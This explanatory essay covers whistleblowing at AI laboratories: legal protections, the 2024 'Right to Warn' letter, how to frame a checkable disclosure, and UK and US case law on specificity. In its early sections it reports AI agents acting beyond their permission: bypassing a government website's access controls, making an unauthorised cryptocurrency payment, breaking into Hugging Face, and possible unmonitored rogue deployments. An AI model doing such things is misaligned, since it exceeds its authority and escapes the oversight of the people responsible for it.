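# Whistleblowing inside AI laboratories: what makes a disclosure specific enough to act on

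## Why outsiders depend on people inside AI companies

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger that they learned about through their work. At the companies developing the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, these insiders might be engineers, safety researchers, contractors or advisers, and they might have left by the time they speak. Many of the things that worry them are not crimes in the ordinary sense, such as a manager skipping a test that the company had promised to run, or a model getting round its controls without anybody outside hearing of it.

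A *disclosure* is an insider's communication of a safety concern to someone who might act on it. For example, an engineer might tell a director that nobody checked whether a new model helps people make biological weapons. The *recipient*, here the director, is whoever receives the disclosure and has some power to respond. The *channel* is the route the disclosure takes, such as a company's anonymous hotline. Disclosures can be public or private, so an email to one's own manager counts.

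### What the public cannot see

When a model is sold to the public, customers complain about it, and academics, rivals and journalists look for its faults. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model used only inside the company that built it produces no such complaints or findings, so regulators depend on what the company chooses to tell them. Companies also run these internal models with fewer restrictions. Some are "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and some can change experimental code or start training runs.

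Outsiders lack much of the information that *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers disclose. This includes what internal models can do, what the company uses them for, which safeguards apply and who is in charge. Some of the questions are very concrete, such as how long the models work without a human steering them, what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make a model fool its monitors. Staff on the right team could answer many of these today.

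Outsiders most obviously depend on insiders for information about unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who believed that human control was falling behind what the models could do. According to Farrell's summary, *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* (2026), some staff wanted training to stop completely, while others thought they could rein the models in. Outsiders can't settle that disagreement because they don't have the models. They may come to depend on insiders even more. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release.

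Even regulators have trouble getting test results. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer, noted that it was unclear whether companies assess internal models as they assess released ones. Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require large developers to file confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. But neither requires the underlying test data or raw incident logs, as Kwon and Casper observe, and neither gives the state an independent way to check the summaries.

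Evaluators invited in by AI companies can see more than other outsiders. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, and read the models' unedited written reasoning. It concluded that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR reached this serious finding without a whistleblower, but its terms of access were weak. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* records that any company could have withdrawn silently partway through, and that companies could redact non-public information about themselves. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it judged neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its core assessment.

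Incident logs also reveal gaps in monitoring. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June. One agent had bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another made an unauthorised payment on 26 June from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI discovered this only in September. The company said it had since extended its monitoring for such behaviour to all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations, which means that monitoring had not previously covered all of them. An employee who ran those systems could have known about the gap at the time.

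OpenAI published these cases itself, and *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that the company was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. But outsiders have sometimes disclosed incidents first. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, recalls that OpenAI disclosed its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. The three write as advocates for whistleblowers, but the order of events matters whatever OpenAI's motives were. Hugging Face could report the breach because it was the victim, whereas a failure that stays on the developer's own servers has no victim to report it.

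A decision to bypass a safety procedure is the hardest thing to see from outside. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee to review models before release. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article drawing on a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told the board in winter 2022 that the committee had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that it had approved only one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, citing a 2026 New Yorker investigation, says Toner found this out by asking for the paperwork.

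Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The Indian outlet Madhyamam reports that another board member, Tasha McCauley, heard of the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Microsoft first denied, then confirmed, that the test had used GPT-4. So even directors, whose job was to oversee the company, depended on someone telling them about the test.

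### When the danger breaks no law

Whistleblower law developed around a simpler case, in which an employee sees the employer break the law and tells the authorities. *Retaliation* means harming an insider for a disclosure, such as dismissing an engineer for writing to a regulator. A *protected disclosure* is one that meets a law's conditions, which makes retaliation for it unlawful. An example is a California worker's report to a state agency about illegal chemical dumping. The worker can be mistaken and still be protected, because the usual test is *reasonable belief*, which *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains as what a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe in the same circumstances.

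California's general whistleblower statute covers reports of violations of a law or regulation, so it does not protect AI insiders who report a serious danger that violates neither. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written before SB 53 passed, gives an example. A company's internal tests show that a model, after a little manipulation, will give highly effective help to someone making a biological weapon, but the company releases it anyway. The statute would protect a tester who warned the government through the proper route only if the release violated a law or regulation.

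New technology tends to produce such cases. LawAI compares AI with Napster, the file-sharing service founded in 1999, whose legality was unclear at first. Legislators have begun to respond, with protections in SB 53 and a bill in Congress, but the older model still shapes much of the law that applies to insiders.

A 2016 federal statute lets people reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A tester worried about a lawful release therefore cannot rely on the statute for protection.

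If the law doesn't address an issue, the obvious standard is the company's own *safety framework*, a published document that sets out which risks the developer tests for and what it will do at given levels of danger. The developer largely writes this itself. According to Kwon and Casper, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI define their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let each company decide when it has changed a model enough to require a new disclosure. Both laws also impose duties when a company uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word.

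A company can also change the rules its conduct is judged against. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework after its Astra model had come near a critical threshold for cyber-attack ability. There may be good reasons to revise a framework after an incident, but conduct that broke the rules in June may comply with them by December. An insider's disclosure therefore has to identify the version in force when the conduct occurred.

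Ganz and Koch add a difficulty specific to safety staff. Finding problems is their job, so an employer can argue that a researcher who reported a danger was merely doing routine work and made no protected disclosure. They defend whistleblowing partly with figures from other industries, where insiders expose 40% of fraud and internal audits expose 16.5%. But fraud is illegal by definition and leaves accounts that an investigator can check, so these figures are weak evidence of how well insiders can expose a danger that no statute yet describes.

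### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies made this complaint publicly on 4 June 2024, in an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. By Time's count, eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, and the other six, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, stayed anonymous. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

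The background was a dispute over OpenAI's exit paperwork. Departing staff had to sign a contract with a non-disparagement clause or lose equity they had already earned. The clause would have barred them for life from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, had refused to sign. OpenAI apologised after the terms became public and promised to drop them from future contracts. Tech Policy Press credits media coverage for the reversal and says the law gave little protection.

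The letter argues that AI companies know a great deal about the abilities and risks of their systems that nobody else knows, but have only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. It says that until governments supervise the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But it also says that confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking to anyone except the company that may be causing the problem, and that ordinary whistleblower law does not help because "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

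The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

- A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not punish such criticism by withholding earned financial benefits.
- It would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
- It would support open criticism, letting staff raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, provided they protected trade secrets.
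- It would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. Once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff would have to try it before going public.

The request concerning confidential information drew the sharpest objection. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI #8*, which collected reactions, quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who supported the spirit of the letter but thought this request would let safety staff reveal secrets on their own judgement. Achiam said that such leaks could be dangerous in themselves, and that staff had always been free to discuss AI risk in public as long as they kept confidences. His objection has some merit, since a published account of how a model helps with weapons could itself give someone that help. But the original problem remains, because employees who can't reveal any confidential facts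 can tell the public only that they are afraid.

The letter did not allege any particular breach. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, another signatory, said his decision to sign was not prompted by anything he wanted to warn about at his current employer or a former one. The signatories wanted people to be able to give warnings safely in the future.

### Two ways to report one problem

Suppose that an insider has found a fault in how a company monitors its AI agents. Both of the following sentences are invented.

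"Management is cutting corners on monitoring because it wants to ship faster."

"The infrastructure team turned off the monitor on our internal coding agent from 3 to 17 March, although section 4 of the safety framework then in force required the monitor. I was on call on 3 March and saw the change in the configuration log."

The sentence about cutting corners is a *general statement of concern*. It may be true, and a director who trusts its author may take it seriously. But management can reply that it cares a great deal about monitoring, and no document will settle who is right. Public warnings from AI staff often take this form. For example, *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 saying that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone.

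The sentence about March is a *specific disclosure*. It states what happened, when, to which system and against which rule, and how the insider knows. A director can ask for the log and read section 4 within the hour. If the log shows the monitor running throughout, the allegation fails. If it shows a gap, the director has *corroboration*, meaning independent confirmation from a document or a second witness, and no longer has to take the insider's word. The allegation about the Indian test of GPT-4 could be checked in this way because it named a model, a country and a missing approval. Microsoft denied it at first, then withdrew the denial.

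Details that help a recipient act on a disclosure can also help an employer work out who made it and punish them. Several hundred employees might have complained about cut corners, but perhaps only two were on call on 3 March. If the insider left out the on-call shift, though, the director couldn't tell whether the claim came from someone who saw the log or someone who heard a rumour. In 2024 three people told reporters that OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush the testing of a new model, GPT-4o, to meet a launch date, and all three withheld their names for fear of retaliation, according to the Sun Journal. The danger extends beyond people who go to the press. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 after a dispute over what they had shared with outside parties.

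## Turning a worry into a claim that can be checked

Insiders usually start with a growing sense that something is wrong, perhaps after a remark in a meeting or a test that finished too soon, rather than with a date and a log entry. They then have to work out which facts lie behind it. The forms and guidance that recipients of disclosures publish are a good place to start, because they show what an official wants to know before opening a case.

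### What recipients ask for

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell their investors, so it is relevant to an AI insider mainly when a developer may have misled investors. But the questions on its complaint form, *Form TCR*, would suit almost any recipient. The complainant gives the date the conduct began, describes the facts in detail and explains why they break the law. The complainant also describes the supporting material they have, says where the rest can be found, explains how and from whom they got the information, and dates any earlier report inside the company. Finally, the complainant makes a declaration under penalty of perjury.

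A person filing a tip with the SEC needs only to name one subject and describe the wrongdoing. Staff then sort the tips, and the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) says they are more likely to send one to investigators if it is "specific, credible, and timely". It helps to name the people involved, give examples of particular transactions and point to non-public material. The SEC may bar someone from its whistleblower programme after three frivolous tips.

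Congressional offices want many of the same facts. The House of Representatives has an Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which advises members' staff but does not take disclosures itself. Its *Whistleblower Intake Checklist* lists questions for staff to ask every insider: how they got the information, whether colleagues can back it up, where else they have reported it, and what they hope the office will do. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, also asks how long the wrongdoing has gone on and what its impact is.

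Two newer channels deal with AI specifically. California's emergency office runs a portal for reporting "critical safety incidents". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires four items in each report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved a model in internal use. In the European Union, the AI Office enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. People with a professional connection to a developer can report to it anonymously and attach documents through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Officials can then ask them questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are. Officials can't question the sender of an anonymous letter, so the letter has to be complete the first time. The House office warns on its *Template Whistleblower Online Intake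 Form* that anonymity may limit what an office can do in response.

Together these requests give seven parts, in roughly the order an insider would write them:

1. What happened, on what date and to which system.
2. The rule, promise or safety level that the event departed from.
3. How the insider knows: by seeing it, reading it or hearing it from somebody.
4. What would confirm it, and who holds that record.
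5. The likely harm, who would suffer it and how soon.
6. Who already knows, and what they answered.
7. What the insider wants the recipient to do.

None of these recipients asks for all seven. The SEC's form, for instance, has no question about what the complainant wants, presumably because the agency itself decides what action to take. But an insider who has written all seven can later go to a different recipient with little rewriting.

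### One worry, rewritten

In April 2025, insiders at OpenAI told reporters something close to "testing is rushed and badly monitored." According to a summary by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, they said the company had cut safety evaluations from months to days and had tested earlier versions of its models than the ones it released. AIWI did not ask the companies in its collection to confirm such accounts. Still, the claim that evaluations were cut from months to days is specific enough for anyone with the test records to check, unlike the claim that testing was "rushed".

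The sentence also contains two complaints, one about testing and one about monitoring. They probably involve different teams and records, so they belong in separate disclosures. The example below develops the complaint about testing. The indented passages are illustrations, and the company, the model "Kestrel 3" and all the dates and figures in them are invented.

A director who receives only the original sentence can ask the head of testing whether testing is rushed, and will hear that it is not. The event, date and system change the conversation:

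> *Illustration:* The company put Kestrel 3 on sale on 9 June. It had run the biological-weapons tests on an earlier version from 26 to 29 May, and nobody repeated them on the version that went on sale.

Now the director can ask which version the team tested, and the answer will be a fact. It might be a harmless fact, however. Perhaps the company never said it would test the final version. The insider therefore adds the rule:

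> *Illustration:* In section 3 of its safety framework, published on 1 April, the company commits to running these tests on the version it will release.

The director can compare the conduct with the company's own promise, and in California a state lawyer might be able to do so too. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so a broken promise can be a breach of law, which many engineers would not guess. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about that compliance, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable. A developer is "large" if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

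Naming the rule also helps the insider avoid reporting to the wrong office. Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" covers certain deaths and injuries, other harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A skipped test doesn't qualify, and someone who tried to explain on the state's portal why it did would notice this before sending anything.

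Next comes the source of the insider's knowledge:

> *Illustration:* I read the test results on 30 May, and they name the version tested. A colleague on the training team told me that training continued for another ten days. I have not seen the training log.

This tells the recipient which statement to rely on and whom to interview about the other. Protect, a British charity that advises whistleblowers, recommends in *Free, confidential whistleblowing advice* that people report what they saw themselves where possible, and not rely solely on hearsay. For US federal employees, Just Security's *Survivor's Guide to Being a Successful Whistleblower in the Federal Government* ranks documents above spoken assertions, and prompt first-hand accounts above late rumours. Hearsay is still worth including if the insider labels it, since the colleague may have the log. The SEC wants to know separately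 about anything that came from a lawyer, because it does not count information covered by attorney-client privilege as a whistleblower's own.

This part can also expose the insider, so the SEC asks complainants to identify any document that could reveal who they are and explain why. An insider can do the same in a letter to any recipient: "Only four people opened this file, so please do not quote it."

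The fourth part is the one that insiders most easily forget:

For example, a whistleblower could write, "The results file identifies the version tested, and the deployment team's release log identifies the version on sale. If the two identifiers match, I am wrong."

A director can now settle the main fact with one email, and a regulator knows which two records to demand. The last sentence matters most because in it the insider states what result would refute the claim. This also shows a sceptical reader that the insider has considered being wrong.

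The insider has attached no documents. *Working with Policymakers as a Whistleblower* (2022), from The Signals Network, another support group, advises people approaching Congress to leave documents out of the first contact and supply a "roadmap" of documents that the office can request. *Congress' Obligations When Working With Whistleblowers*, from the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, similarly advises House staff to ask first for a summary and how the insider learned of the problem, because an employer may call the documents stolen. A later section covers what an insider may lawfully hand over. A roadmap can also point to records that a company must keep by law. Under SB 53, a developer that blacks out part of a published safety document must retain the full text for five years.

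Up to this point a reader could still shrug and say that the company broke a procedural promise. So the insider describes the harm:

> *Illustration:* The earlier version scored 5 points below the level at which the framework requires extra safeguards. Each of the last three rounds of training had raised the score by 3 to 8 points. I do not know whether Kestrel 3 has passed that level, but if it has, any subscriber can already get dangerous help from it.

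The word "already" lets the recipient judge how fast to act. A model on sale can do harm immediately, whereas a model due for release in the autumn leaves time for a committee to review the concern. SB 53 makes a similar distinction for developers, who have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

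Then the insider records who has been told:

> *Illustration:* I emailed the head of testing on 10 June and got a reply on 12 June that the two versions were "close enough" and that no new tests were planned.

The recipient now has the company's defence in advance and can ask whether anyone measured how close the versions were. The dates also establish what management knew and when. Protect suggests following up any conversation with a manager by email or letter, which creates this kind of record even if the manager replies only in person. The manager's reply might also be right. ICAEW, a British accountants' body, reminds would-be whistleblowers that there may be an innocent or good explanation, and it is better to hear it early from a manager than months later from the company's lawyers.

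Finally, the request:

> *Illustration:* I ask the board's safety committee to compare the two identifiers this week and, if they differ, to have the tests run on the version now on sale.

The Signals Network tells insiders to be clear about their "asks", such as an investigation or help against retaliation. The recipient must be able to do what is asked. A board committee can order a test, while a congressional office can write to the company and demand the identifiers, so the last sentence of the disclosure depends on the recipient, a choice covered in a later section. A small request with a date is also hard to ignore, because a committee that refused to compare two identifiers would have to explain why.

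All seven passages fit easily on a page. Public Citizen's *2018 Whistleblower Summit* reports similar advice for people approaching Congress, who are told to bring a timeline and a fact sheet of one or two pages.

### How much a confirmed detail is worth

A recipient who reads a disclosure has to estimate how likely it is that something is seriously wrong. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for revising such an estimate when new evidence arrives. In its simplest form it uses odds:

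odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if there is a serious breach, divided by the probability of seeing it if there is none. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of how likely a serious breach is.

Suppose a recipient starts with a 5% probability of a serious breach, or odds of 1 to 19. Staff complain of rushed testing at careful companies too, especially just before a launch, so suppose such a complaint is only twice as likely where there is a breach. It would raise the odds to 2 to 19, a probability of about 9.5%. Evidence that is twenty times as likely where there is a breach would instead raise the odds to 20 to 19, a probability of about 51%.

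Counting cases makes it easier to see where a ratio of twenty might come from. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that 50 of 1,000 product launches involve a serious breach. Someone complains of rushed testing at 20 of those 50 (40%) and at 190 of the other 950 (20%). The recipient therefore has 210 complaints, of which 20 concern a real breach, which gives the 9.5%.

Suppose the recipient now compares the version identifiers in all 210 cases. They differ in all 20 cases with a breach and in 19 of the other 190, where the reasons are harmless, such as a late correction that left the model's abilities unchanged. The recipient can drop the 171 cases in which the identifiers match. Of the 39 that remain, 20 are breaches, or 51%. The complaint had a ratio of 2 and the mismatch has a ratio of 10, which multiply to give a combined ratio of 20.

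Before anyone checked the records, the identifiers and dates in the disclosure were almost no evidence that it was true. A person who is mistaken or lying can write "26 May" as easily as a person who is right, and a longer story, if anything, has more places to be wrong. The details make it possible to check the claim, and the result of that check can make the claim more or less likely. In this illustration, matching identifiers would clear the company.

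It also matters which details are confirmed. Confirming that Kestrel 3 went on sale on 9 June adds nothing, because anyone could have read it in the news. Confirming a non-public detail, such as the name of the results file, helps somewhat because it shows that the insider had access. Only confirming the mismatch bears directly on the breach. Three colleagues who all heard the story from one engineer also add much less than three who each opened the file, because they would repeat any mistake the engineer made.

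A probability of 51% is far from proof, and a recipient who started at 1% would reach only about 17% on the same evidence. This is one reason a stranger's disclosure needs more supporting evidence than a trusted colleague's. But comparing two identifiers takes minutes, and it turns a complaint that is probably unfounded into one that is about as likely as not to be true, so few recipients could justify dropping the complaint at that point.

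### Where drafts go wrong

The most common mistake is probably to state an inference as a fact. Suppose the insider on the Kestrel project writes, "Management hid the results from the board," but knows only that the slides for the June board meeting had no page on the tests. If the chief executive briefed the directors orally, the accusation is false and the rest of the disclosure looks unreliable. The insider should be, in ICAEW's words, "a witness, not a complainant", and report the missing page as a fact, adding if necessary, "I infer from this that the board did not know."

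Other drafts name no rule. "The company should have waited for better safeguards" is an opinion about policy, and the recipient has nothing to compare it with. Just Security warns federal employees that disagreement over policy does not by itself earn legal protection. Different laws cover AI insiders, but the practical difficulty is the same. If no rule exists, the insider should say so and base the disclosure on the danger. SB 53 gives a way to judge its size, since the law defines a catastrophic risk partly as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

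Combining several complaints in one disclosure weakens all of them. If an insider makes three independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right (an illustrative figure), the chance that all three are right is 51%. Management will answer the weakest one and treat the matter as closed. The worst thing to add is a personal grievance, such as a refused promotion, because the employer can point to it as the motive. An insider with three serious concerns should write three disclosures, or at least number the claims so that each can be judged on its own.

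Engineers tend to make the opposite mistake and write accurately but only for other engineers. "The evaluation used a checkpoint from before the final reinforcement learning phase" will alarm a colleague, but a congressional aide won't know why it matters. The sentence also needs to state the consequence, "so the tests could have missed dangerous abilities that the product now has." The Signals Network encourages insiders to do the congressional staff's work where they can, including explaining documents and drafting questions for an office to send.

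False precision looks rigorous but is easy to attack. An insider who writes that Kestrel 3 "raises the risk of an attack by 37%" will have to explain how the figure was calculated, and such figures are usually invented. Giving the time of a meeting as "14:07" is also false precision if the insider remembers only that it was after lunch. One wrong number gives the employer a simple rebuttal, and knowingly entering a false one on the SEC's form can lead to prosecution. Protect reassures people that they do not have to be wholly accurate. Approximate details such as "in late May" or "between 20 and 30 people had access" can still be checked.

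### When part of the knowledge is missing

Few insiders can fill in all seven parts, and trying to may do harm. Protect's *Raising a Whistleblowing Concern* stresses that investigating is not the insider's job and that speaking up early matters more, so long as the concern is specific. It is usually best to state the gap in the disclosure: "I do not know whether anyone repeated the tests after 9 June. The head of testing would." This is nearly as useful as the answer, because the recipient learns whom to ask. If the insider leaves the point out, the recipient may wonder whether the omission was deliberate.

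A tester may know exactly what the company did but not whether other developers do the same, and so have no standard to judge it by. Through AIWI's *Third Opinion* service, an insider can send a question on an anonymous form, leaving out anything confidential, and AIWI finds independent experts to answer it. In AIWI's example, an employee called Tom works at a laboratory that does not publish its evaluations of its models. He first asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" AIWI helps him turn this into a question about thresholds, asking on what grounds a laboratory should decide whether to publish, when it should not, and what leading laboratories have done in public. The answers would give Tom a standard against which to compare his employer.

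The service's experts never see the confidential facts, so they can't tell Tom whether anything went wrong at his company. In the example the answers take three weeks, which is far too slow if a dangerous model is already on sale. The question can also reveal who wrote it. AIWI suggests asking whether a well-informed colleague who read it could guess where it came from.

An insider may instead hold a single fact that means little alone. Psst's *About Us* compares such facts to pieces of a puzzle and gives one suspicious line of code as an example. Psst is a non-profit that helps people bring out information in the public interest, and it runs a digital "safe" for these facts. According to TIME, a depositor can ask Psst's lawyers to do nothing unless someone else raises a similar concern, and the lawyers then introduce the two if both agree. The Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification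 and Collective Safety with Psst* describes the design as an "information escrow", which holds reports about one company until there are enough to release together.

Escrow is appealing because two independent reports of the same thing are much harder to explain away than one, and neither person has to go first. But if nobody else deposits a report, the first one stays sealed. Escrow is therefore a reasonable choice for a pattern that builds up over months, such as a habit of shortening tests, but a poor one for a danger that could hurt people this week.

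AIWI stresses in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that people using the European channel do not need definite proof, since EU whistleblower law also requires only a reasonable belief. The AI Office has promised to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six at most. Its officials may send questions in the meantime, so an anonymous insider whose report has gaps needs to keep checking the inbox.

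## How courts decide whether a disclosure is specific enough

A court can usually help an insider fired over a disclosure only if the disclosure met the law's conditions, and employers often argue that it was too vague to meet them. The leading cases concern an insurance broker, a schools adviser, a police chief and a drug-testing nurse, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork.

"Specific" also means different things in different laws. British judges look for specific facts in the disclosure. The law for US federal employees requires a specific danger, meaning one that is fairly likely and fairly near. The US law on corporate fraud used to require a specific link between the complaint and a particular kind of offence.

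### Facts and allegations in the United Kingdom

Section 43B of the Employment Rights Act 1996 covers a worker who discloses "information" that the worker reasonably believes tends to show one of six things. These include a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to somebody's health or safety, and the deliberate concealment of any of the others. The event may be past, present or likely. Since 2013 the worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest.

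The word "information" proved difficult to interpret. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Cavendish Munro Professional Risks Management Ltd v Geduld* (2009, usually cited as 2010), a director of an insurance broking firm had fallen out with his two fellow directors. His solicitors sent a letter that proposed a settlement and described his complaints only in general terms, and the firm dismissed him. The tribunal held that the letter set out his position but conveyed no information. In its example of a hospital, reporting that "the wards have not been cleaned for the past two weeks" gives information, while saying "you are not complying with Health and Safety requirements" makes an allegation.

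This contrast is problematic because a statement can be both information and an allegation. If the hospital insists that it cleaned the wards, the worker's statement that it didn't is also an allegation. *Whistling to no avail* (2018) criticises the decision for distracting from the main issue, whether the worker reasonably believed that something was wrong.

The Court of Appeal addressed the confusion in *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018). Karen Kilraine, who worked on raising school standards for a London council, complained in a December 2009 letter of "numerous incidents of inappropriate behaviour towards me, including repeated sidelining". An employment tribunal rejected this as an allegation that contained no information. The Court of Appeal held that the tribunal was wrong to treat allegations and information as opposites, but Kilraine still lost. A disclosure needs "sufficient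 factual content and specificity" to be capable of showing one of the six listed matters, and "inappropriate" was too vague to do that.

Kilraine also relied on a June 2010 email in which she described reporting a safeguarding issue at a school to her manager and quoted the manager's unhelpful reply. The court accepted that the email had enough factual content but rejected it because one manager's poor response on one day did not tend to show that the council had broken its legal duty to have general safeguarding arrangements. An insider can therefore describe an event precisely and still lose because the event doesn't tend to show any of the listed wrongs.

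A vague statement can qualify if its context supplies the missing facts. The court said a worker would make a qualifying disclosure by taking a manager to a hospital ward, pointing at needles left lying around and saying only that the hospital is breaking the safety rules. By the same reasoning, an AI tester who opens a log on a manager's screen and says "this isn't safe" may have done enough. But the tester would have to explain the context when bringing a claim, and the employer could dispute what was on the screen. An email describing the log, sent the same afternoon, would settle that dispute.

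### A "substantial and specific danger"

The US Whistleblower Protection Act covers federal employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". It protects a government scientist who tests AI models, but not the staff of the company that built them. Its wording still matters to company staff because legislators have reused it in newer AI laws.

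The best-known case concerns Teresa Chambers, then chief of the United States Park Police. In November 2003 she told the Washington Post that her force lacked money and officers, and in July 2004 her agency removed her. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, treated her remarks as a disagreement about policy. The Board would have protected them only if no reasonable person could have defended the policy.

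In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that the Board was wrong to apply the test for gross mismanagement. An employee who reveals that a budget puts people in danger may qualify for protection, even if the budget is lawful and debatable and the employee is also criticising it.

To explain which dangers count, the court quoted two examples from a 1978 Senate report. The law protects an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who alleges that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate, but not an employee of the Environmental Protection Agency who complains that the agency is not doing enough for the environment. Earlier rulings had excluded any "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril" and any danger that might only arise in the future. The Federal Circuit set out three factors: how likely the harm is, how soon it may come, and how bad it would be.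 The first two affect whether the danger is specific, and the third affects whether it is substantial.

Two years later, in *Chambers v. DOI* (2010), the Federal Circuit applied these factors to individual statements in the newspaper article. Chambers had said that accidents were increasing on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. This statement qualified because the harm was serious and had already happened, and she had identified its cause. Her statement that she had asked for $8 million more was just as exact, but it did not qualify because it described a budget request rather than a danger. The Board's two members had disagreed about her remark that the force had too few officers to protect the city's green spaces, and the court did not decide whether it qualified.

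Chambers did not get her job back at that point, even with the qualifying statement. More than six years after the interview, the court returned the case to the Board to decide whether the remaining misconduct charges justified removing her.

### From "definitively and specifically" to reasonable belief

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids publicly traded companies to retaliate against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a violation of SEC rules or federal law against defrauding shareholders. The Act does not list danger to the public, so an AI insider needs to link a safety concern to one of these offences. For instance, the insider might report that the company released a model without testing it after telling investors that it tests every model before release.

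The Administrative Review Board, part of the US Department of Labor, decides these claims. In *Platone v. FLYi* (2006), an airline employee had reported a problem with payments for pilots' missed flights. The Board ruled that a complaint must relate "definitively and specifically" to the subject matter of the statute (quoted by the law firm Gibson Dunn, 2006). The Board thought the employee had raised only a possible breach of a union's internal policy and a concern about collecting a debt. A report that the company was materially misstating its finances would have qualified.

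The Administrative Review Board abandoned this test in *Sylvester v. Parexel International LLC* (2011), which is closer to an AI testing failure than the other cases are. Parexel tests drugs for their manufacturers. According to the complaints, in March 2006 a research nurse, Theresa Neuschafer, found that the charts of four people in a trial did not record when they had taken certain cognitive tests. A colleague filled the gaps with the current time. Neuschafer and a department manager, Kathy Sylvester, both reported false clinical data, and the study's coordinator told Neuschafer it was "no big deal". Parexel fired both women within five months. A judge dismissed their claims, partly because neither had mentioned fraud, shareholders or securities when she complained.

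The Board reversed that decision. An employee needs only to believe, sincerely and reasonably, that the conduct breaks one of the listed laws. She need not name the law or prove each element of fraud, and she can report a violation that has not yet happened if she reasonably expects it. The Board traced the phrase "definitively and specifically" to nuclear-safety cases, in which courts had used it to limit a broad catch-all clause that Sarbanes-Oxley does not contain.

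O'Brien and Keating overstated the ruling in *New SOX Decision Expands Scope of Protection to General Complaints* when they told employers that workers could now qualify "simply by making general complaints". Sylvester had named the colleagues and explained which times they had invented, but had left out the legal label.

Not all federal courts followed the Board. The Department of Labor's *Protected Activity under the Whistleblower Protection Provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX)* (2015), a research memorandum for the department's judges, records that the Third Circuit accepted the new approach in 2013 and the Sixth Circuit did so in 2015. The Fourth Circuit had adopted the older phrase in 2008 and declined to reconsider it in 2014. But it had interpreted the phrase mildly, to mean that employees must identify the conduct they believe to be illegal. An insider who describes the conduct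 clearly should meet that requirement in any of these courts.

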